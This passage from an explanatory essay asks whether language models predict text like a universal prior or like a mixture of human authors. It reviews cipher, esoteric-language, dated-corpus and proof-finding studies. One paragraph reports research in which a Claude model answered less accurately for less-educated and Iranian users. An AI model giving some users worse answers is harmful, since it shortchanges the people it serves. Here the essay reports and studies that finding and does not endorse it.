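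The results for models whose excess settled do not favour either account. A universal prior updated on web text would give random-looking digits some weight, since the web contains plenty of them, and so would an author mixture that includes a random typist. The results for models that fell more than 100 bits behind are hard to reconcile with either account. If one web document in a million is a patternless list of digits, which is a guess, either ideal predictor would lose only about 20 bits recognising one. The most likely explanation is that these networks approximate their ideal poorly on unusual input, as Li and Teng's bound allows.

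Another test checked whether any mixture of the listed programs, whatever the weights, could produce a model's predictions. No mixture could in 80 of 91 tests, and in the other 11 the models' answers to identical queries varied too much to tell. But every model gives some probability to sequences that none of the listed programs prints, and so does the universal prior, which includes far more programs. Zenil and colleagues acknowledge that any model not confined to the list must fail this test.

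### Model size, number formatting and tokens

The measure closest to the original question is how fast a model's loss rises with the length of the program that generated the sequence. On the researchers' scale, 0 matches the mixture over programs and 1 matches KT, which ignores program length. The table gives the range for each group of models.

| Models | Parameters (billions) | Bits behind KT after 24 digits | Position on the scale |
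|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 (Alibaba) | 0.8 to 27 | 4 to 55 | 0.08 to 1.42 |
| gemma-4 (Google) | 2 to 31 | 39 to 125 | 0.70 to 2.47 |
| Ministral-3 (Mistral) | 14 | 5 to 7 | 0.06 to 0.11 |
| Qwen3-30B (Alibaba) | 30 | 7 to 8 | 0.14 to 0.20 |

Among the Qwen3.5 models, the position fell from 1.42 for the smallest to 0.08 for the largest, which would suggest that larger models come closer to weighting programs by length. Among the gemma-4 models, it rose from 0.70 at 2 billion parameters to 1.63 at 31 billion. Zenil and colleagues therefore claim no effect of size in either direction, and point out that a study of only one family would have found a clear trend.

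Formatting could also account for much of the difference. The researchers gave the models bare digits with nothing before them and excluded models whose tokens group several digits. When a space followed each digit, most of the improvement with size among the Qwen3.5 models disappeared, leaving only the improvement from 9 to 27 billion parameters. The measure for one gemma-4 model fell from 2.47 to −1.74. Because the measure changes this much with spacing, it is weak evidence of which programs a model favors.

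The researchers also ignored any probability that models gave to tokens other than the three digits, which was up to 83% for one model, and rescaled the rest. Rescaling can only raise the probability of the digit that comes next, and so lower the loss, so it doesn't explain why the models failed the bound. But it affects the position on the scale, which closely tracked how much probability the researchers discarded, except in one family.

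Further training seems to matter less. The last two rows of the table each compare a base model with versions of it trained to follow instructions or to reason, and the positions within each row barely differ. All of these models are near the end of the scale that matches the mixture over programs. That doesn't clearly favor the universal prior, because an author mixture could have the same position. The shortest programs on the list print constant sequences and short repeating blocks, which are also the sequences that people are most likely to write.

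Several researchers on both sides have a stake in the answer. Zenil and colleagues argue that language models need an added search over explicit programs, and recommend methods that Zenil helped develop. Zenil's group also promotes its own benchmark, which Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues present in *SuperARC* as a test for superintelligence based on the same theory. Genewein and his four co-authors worked for Google DeepMind, which builds large language models, and the GPT-2 experimenter had co-written one of the papers that link language models to Solomonoff induction. The limitations reported on both sides are more detailed than the headlines, and the title of Zenil's paper goes well beyond its measurements.

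### An exact reference for larger models

The 26 models are much smaller than the leading commercial systems. In *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, Ozelim and Zenil (2026) tested models with up to 675 billion parameters, as well as frontier systems. They enumerated all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions for a simple universal machine. Its five instructions move along a tape of bits, flip a bit, or begin or end a loop. They weighted the programs by length, so they could calculate exactly what the evidence in a prompt implies under this prior. In some tasks, the model sees a program's outputs for a few inputs and must give the output for another. In others, it sees an output one bit at a time.

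The models answered up to 92% of the questions correctly, but their probabilities matched the reference poorly. Of the 46 obtainable sets of probabilities, 45 were further from the reference than a predictor that gives 0, 1 and the end of the output equal probability at every step. Larger models answered more questions correctly but did not come closer to the reference. As the models saw more examples, they stopped solving one task for every two they newly solved. The reference stopped solving one for every nine, and always solved it again later.

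However, the reference depends on the machine. The machine's tape starts as all zeros, so under the raw prior the first bit is 1 only 28% of the time. Ozelim and Zenil removed this bias by treating each program the same as its mirror image, in which 0s and 1s are swapped. Other features of the machine still affect the reference, and the prompt mentions only "one fixed program" and doesn't describe the machine or the weights. A model that gives more weight to the kinds of programs people write would be far from this reference even if its inference were perfect, and so would a universal prior updated on web text. Ozelim and Zenil say that a test in which the prompt describes the machine is still needed.

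They also use a measure that does not involve the reference. The models had already lost more than 10 bits on 86.7% of 23,998 sequences. The true program loses nothing on its own output, so by the bound on excess loss, a mixture that made the same predictions would have to give that program a weight below 1/1,024. This is consistent with our estimate that a universal prior updated on web text could lose about 100 bits. Some sequences end within nine digits, too early to show whether the loss would have levelled off.

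A model could also look for the program explicitly. *The KoLMogorov Test* (2025) asked models to write short Python programs that print given sequences of 128 symbols. GPT-4o did best among the models that received only a prompt, and larger models were generally more accurate. But every prompted model's programs were, on average, longer than the sequences compressed with gzip, a standard tool. Small models trained for the task clearly beat the prompted models on artificial sequences. GPT-4o is now several generations old, so these scores probably understate what current models can do.

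## Tests on human text: how common the task is, who seems to be writing, and when

A program that shifts every letter of a message 12 places along the alphabet is as short as one that shifts every letter 13 places, so program length alone gives no reason for a language model to handle one shift better than the other. But people write far more messages with a shift of 13, because online forums use it to hide spoilers. A predictor that learned from human writers may therefore have seen many examples of the 13-place shift and hardly any of the 12-place shift.

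### Common and rare versions of the same task

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) used pairs like this to test GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading models. They asked the models to decode 100 sentences from a news site at each of the 25 possible shifts. Each prompt stated the shift and gave an example. They also counted how often people use each shift in C4, a large sample of web text, and found that 1, 3 and 13 are the most common.

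GPT-4 decoded at least half of the sentences at these three shifts and fewer than 3% at any other. It got 82% right with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and 2% with a shift of 2. Accuracy doesn't follow frequency exactly, since GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with 13, which is by far the most common in C4. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may have contained a different mix of documents from C4.

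Other tasks gave similar results. Pig Latin moves the consonants at the start of each word to the end and adds "ay", and the researchers invented a version that adds "uv" instead. The common formula in the table converts Celsius to Fahrenheit.

| Task | Common version | GPT-4's accuracy | Rare version | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form an acronym | From first letters | 76% | From second letters | 3% |
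| Apply a formula | (9/5)x + 32 | 33% | (7/5)x + 31 | 0% |
| Sort a list of words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse order | 32% |
| Encode a sentence | Pig Latin | 39% | Invented version | 13% |

GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well in ascending order (82%) and descending order (80%), and web pages mention the two orders about equally often. Sorting backwards therefore does not seem to be harder in itself.

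Neither ideal predictor would make these errors. The prompt in this experiment stated the shift, and even a mixture that had to infer it would start with a shift of 2 only about 6 bits behind a shift of 13, which is about 60 times as common on the web. If each letter that decodes to plausible English gives 2 bits of evidence, three letters make up the difference. The errors don't look like imitations of human errors either, since a person who can count back 13 letters can count back two.

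The likelier cause is that a trained network only approximates the mixture. Li and Teng's upper bound on a network's excess loss includes the term η/w, which is 60 times as large for a source that is 60 times as rare. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) reports a direct test of this explanation. The researchers inserted examples of chosen tasks into training text at set frequencies, then trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on it. The larger models learned rare tasks that the smaller ones did not.

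A limited network that approximated a universal prior already updated on web text would also do worst on rare tasks. The frequency effect is therefore evidence only against a universal prior that has not been updated on human text. The output of random programs, on which Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks, should contain all 25 shifts about equally often.

### Common and rare answers

McCoy and colleagues also kept the task the same and varied the answer. They replaced some words in the news sentences with unlikely words of the same length, so that "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" They then shuffled the words of these altered sentences to make a third set. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of the original sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones.

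They explain this with Bayes' rule:

P(answer | message) is proportional to P(message | answer) × P(answer).

For an exact decoder, the first factor on the right is zero for every answer except one, so it doesn't matter how common the answer is. But for a network that decodes imprecisely, the factor is nonzero for several answers. Suppose that, by the network's rough decoding, the coded message is 50 times as likely under the true sentence as under a wrong one, but the wrong one is 1,000 times as common in human text. The odds are then 20 to 1 in favour of the wrong sentence.

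GPT-4's mistakes look like the result of such a calculation. With a shift of 12, it decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The first four words have the right lengths and one of them is correct, so GPT-4 used some information from the coded message, but most of the sentence came from the probabilities it had learned for English text.

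Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, found that GPT-4o, a later model, also relied on these expectations. It decoded 100%, 80% and 68% of English texts at shifts of 3, 6 and 9. For nonsense words, the figures were 28%, 40% and 32%, so the common shift of 3 had no advantage. Musawi and Lu suspect that GPT-4o had memorised the coded forms of ordinary words. Knowing English would also help it correct its slips in English texts, but not in nonsense words. Each figure comes from only 25 texts, so small differences between them mean little.

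A universal prior updated on the corpus would favour common sentences in the same way. Without the corpus, it would give a news sentence and its shuffled version similar probabilities, because neither has a program much shorter than itself.

### Reasoning models

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train its o1 model to work through a problem in a long chain of thought before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the 2023 tests on an early version of the model. It did about equally well on the common and rare versions of each task, often with nearly perfect scores.

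The researchers then made the tasks harder, and some differences came back. When every word in a list began with i, o1 sorted the list better in alphabetical order than in reverse. With unusual sentences, it decoded a shift of 13 better than a shift of 12. It used far more tokens on second-letter acronyms (99.9% correct) than on first-letter ones (100% correct). The probability of the answer still had a large effect, with accuracy on the cipher ranging from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable.

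*Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) tested decoding across all 25 shifts. OpenAI's o3-mini, a successor to o1, got 98% right at its highest reasoning setting, while GPT-4o got 80% and Llama 3.1, a large open model from Meta, got 44%. Each message was a single seven-letter string that is common in web text, so these scores show that rare shifts had become easy for o3-mini, but they don't show whether rare answers had become easy too.

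### Unfamiliar programming languages

Programming gives a harder version of the frequency test, because programmers can state the same problem in a language that millions of people use or in one that hardly anyone does. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) gave 80 short problems to five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The best models solved all of them in Python and JavaScript. In five obscure languages, with the documentation in the prompt, no model solved more than 11%.

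One of the obscure languages, Brainfuck, has only eight commands, so a program that runs Brainfuck code can be very short. Brainfuck is also very rare in human text. Sharma and Chopra counted 2,028 public GitHub repositories labelled Brainfuck, against 684,596 for Python.

Rarity doesn't fully explain the results, though. The best score was about 11% in Befunge-98, which has 86 repositories, but only 6% in Brainfuck and zero in Whitespace, which has 125 repositories. The inventors of these languages also made them awkward on purpose. A language with a short definition can still be hard to write in, because the programs that solve a given problem may be long and hard to find.

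Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave models the same problems in four of the languages and let them edit files and run code. GPT-5.4 now solved 99.7% on average and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, they often wrote Python programs that printed the code they needed. When the researchers banned this method in Brainfuck, GPT-5.4's score fell from 79 of the 80 problems to 29, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 64 to 27.

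The strongest models often handled a rare language by working through a common one. This relied on what they had learned about the common language, and Python, JavaScript and Rust all worked. The weaker models had the same tools but gained much less, and Kimi K2.5, an open model, solved only 11%. These scores measure a system that can test its own code and try again, so they are weak evidence about the probabilities that the underlying network assigns to Brainfuck programs.

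### Cues about the writer

Suppose half the web pages containing a certain question come from an expert site, where 90% of answers are correct, and half from a casual forum, where 60% are. A predictor with only this information gives the correct answer a probability of 75%. If the question contains a misspelling that is four times as common on the forum, the probability falls to 66%, whereas a program that computes the answer does not use the misspelling.

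A universal prior updated on the corpus would make the same adjustment, because one of its hypotheses is that answers differ between sites, and the corpus supports that hypothesis. Only a prior that had seen no human text would lack a reason to connect spelling with accuracy. Tests of such cues can show that a model has learned about people, but they can't distinguish the author mixture from the universal prior once both have learned from the same text.

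*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) uses pairs of biographies, some set in the United States and some in Iran, that share hobbies, interests and other details but differ in level of education. A version of Claude answered questions significantly less accurately when given the less educated person's biography than when given none, and it was least accurate for the less educated person in Iran. Llama 3 did better with these biographies than without them, with one exception. If text prediction alone caused the effect in Claude, we would expect a similar effect in Llama 3. Both models had also received further training as assistants, which could change how a model adapts its answers to the person asking.

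*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) includes older models that are closer to pure text predictors. The researchers gave five models texts in African American English or Standard American English and asked whether the speaker had a high or low IQ. RoBERTa, a network that learned by filling in missing words, chose low for 63% of the African American English texts and 51% of the others. The smallest GPT-2 chose low slightly less often for the African American English texts (12% against 13%), and the prejudice was generally weaker in smaller models.

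These judgements probably come from what people have written about speakers of each dialect, so they are better evidence that the models have learned what authors believe about those speakers than that the models have learned facts about them.

It is hard to change who seems to be writing without changing other features of the text. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares several ways of signalling a user's race, including dialect and earlier conversations. The type of cue explained 45% of the variation in the prompts' reading level, so an apparent effect of race could partly be due to simpler or more complicated language. In a regression that controlled for this, the race that a model inferred affected its answers more than the race that the researchers meant to signal, wherever the effects were significant. This is what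 one would expect if the answers depend on an estimate of a latent variable.

Recent models can infer a surprising amount about authors, but not reliably. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 identified who wrote recent research papers and public reviews. It did better with the full text than with only the topic, so it was not just guessing who works on the subject. But a full paper contains more ideas as well as more of the author's style, and either could have helped.

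*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports that models can badly misjudge an author's age. Six leading models had to match short answers about happiness to the ages of the people who wrote them. The study used only three answers on one topic and had no human baseline, so the errors may partly reflect how little information three short answers contain.

### Models whose text stops at a date

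No author in a corpus that ends in 1930 knew about the Second World War. Researchers can therefore train a model only on old text and measure how well it predicts descriptions of later events. A modern model is not an adequate substitute, because neither prompting nor fine-tuning removes all traces of the present, according to work by Underwood and colleagues that *Lüshi-1840* (2026) cites.

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a model with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court cases. They measured its log loss on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. The loss per byte was higher for events after 1930, rising most sharply for the 1950s and 1960s and then levelling off.

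A rise like this needs a comparison, since later descriptions might be harder for any model to predict. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) provide one in *A Language Model from 1913*. They trained TypewriterLM, with 7.24 billion parameters, on English texts published from 1700 to 1913, and tested it on descriptions of 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines. Models trained on old text predicted events after their cutoffs less well, while the loss of a modern Llama model stayed comparatively flat for events from 1700 to 2025.

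The comparison shows that the cutoff matters, but it doesn't measure how badly the old models predict history. Suppose the loss on a 100-byte description rises by half a bit per byte after the cutoff, or 50 bits. If well-informed people had given the event a probability of 1%, the event itself would account for only 6.6 of those bits. Most of the rest would come from unfamiliar names, technical terms and turns of phrase. A better test of foresight would compare two descriptions with almost the same words, such as one in which a country wins a war and one in which it loses.

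Treating these losses as forecasts has another problem. In a corpus that ends in 1930, any document that describes 1969 is fiction or prediction. A predictor that treats new documents as further draws from the same corpus should therefore predict 1969 as writers of the time imagined it. To predict 1969 as it actually was, it needs a hypothesis in which people keep writing after 1930 about a world that keeps changing. Both an author mixture and a universal prior can include such a hypothesis.

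The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports how talkie, the model in its title, answered questions about the future. In its answers, a second world war was doubtful, and the world of 2026 was one of steamships, railways and penny novels. These answers are plausible imitations of people in 1930, but they don't show what probabilities the model gives to reports of later events. Christiano's distinction between predicting the news and predicting a person suggests that these are separate questions.

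Keeping modern knowledge out is also difficult. The 13-billion-parameter talkie can give some details of the United Nations and the division of Germany, presumably because some later texts or modern notes got past the filter. Luo and colleagues mention that another model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, wrote "Digitized by Google". Training a model to chat can also introduce modern influences. Levine and colleagues used Claude to judge talkie's answers, and after this training an earlier, smaller version tended to write in lists. For the conversational TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues restricted the training answers to words from the historical source passage, plus a few function words such as "the".

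A universal prior updated on the same old text also predicts a model's surprise at later events, since the text doesn't contain them. Without data, nothing in a universal prior would make 1930 special. Researchers could better distinguish the two accounts by asking cutoff models for ideas that are simple to state and supported by the evidence of the time, but that no author had proposed.

Levine and colleagues quote a question from Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, about whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. They haven't tested this. Astronomers already knew by 1911 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. If the new theory takes fewer extra bits to state than it saves in encoding the observations, a universal prior updated on those observations will favour it over Newton's, however few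 people would think of it. An author mixture gives the new theory a weight that depends on how often physicists propose correct new theories, and predicting with the mixture still requires working out what such a theory would say.

In a smaller test, Levine and colleagues showed models trained on pre-1931 text a few Python functions and asked them to write others, with 100 attempts at each problem. The models did far worse than modern models of the same design, though they improved slowly with size. Their correct solutions were all one-line programs or small changes to the examples. One model, talkie, changed a plus sign to a minus sign to turn a function that encodes a shift cipher into one that decodes it. No author in the corpus had written Python, so these models can do more than repeat the corpus, but they could have written their solutions by copying and editing the examples.

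Other researchers have trained families of models with different cutoffs. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents models of Polish from before 1918, lists several, including ChronoGPT, which has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024. With a family like this, researchers can measure how much one more year of text improves a model's forecast of the same event, and how quickly forecasts get worse as they reach further past the cutoff.

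### Mathematics that no person had written

If an AI system proves a theorem that no person has proved, the proof is weak evidence about what text prediction teaches, and so weak evidence against the author account. Developers also use reinforcement learning to train the systems that attempt such proofs, as OpenAI did with o1, and this training rewards correct answers whether or not a person would write them. Yudkowsky's argument that prediction is not capped at the ability of the best author also allows for such a proof.

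A small shift in probability can make a large difference to what a system can do. Suppose a base model writes a valid proof of a certain theorem once in 10,000 attempts, and reinforcement learning raises this to one in ten. That is an increase by a factor of 1,000, or about 10 bits. Even without this training, 10,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of producing at least one valid proof, and a program that checks proofs could pick it out. So a whole system may produce a proof to which its text predictor assigns a very low probability.

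An author mixture can also give some probability to a new proof. If a proof has 40 steps, and a mathematician who had reached each step would take the next one with probability 1/2, the mixture gives the whole proof a probability of 2^−40, even if nobody has written all the steps together before. A universal prior updated on the mathematical literature could give it a similar probability for the same reason.

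Proofs that no mathematician would look for would be more informative. A very short program can list every possible formal proof in order of length and stop at the first one that proves a given theorem. If a document states a theorem and then gives this program's output, the universal prior loses only a fixed number of bits on the proof, even if the search would take longer than the age of the universe. An author mixture with realistic limits on computing time has no writer who could find such a proof. A fair test would measure the log loss of a base model, before any reinforcement learning, on the shortest formal proofs of theorems whose published proofs take a different route.
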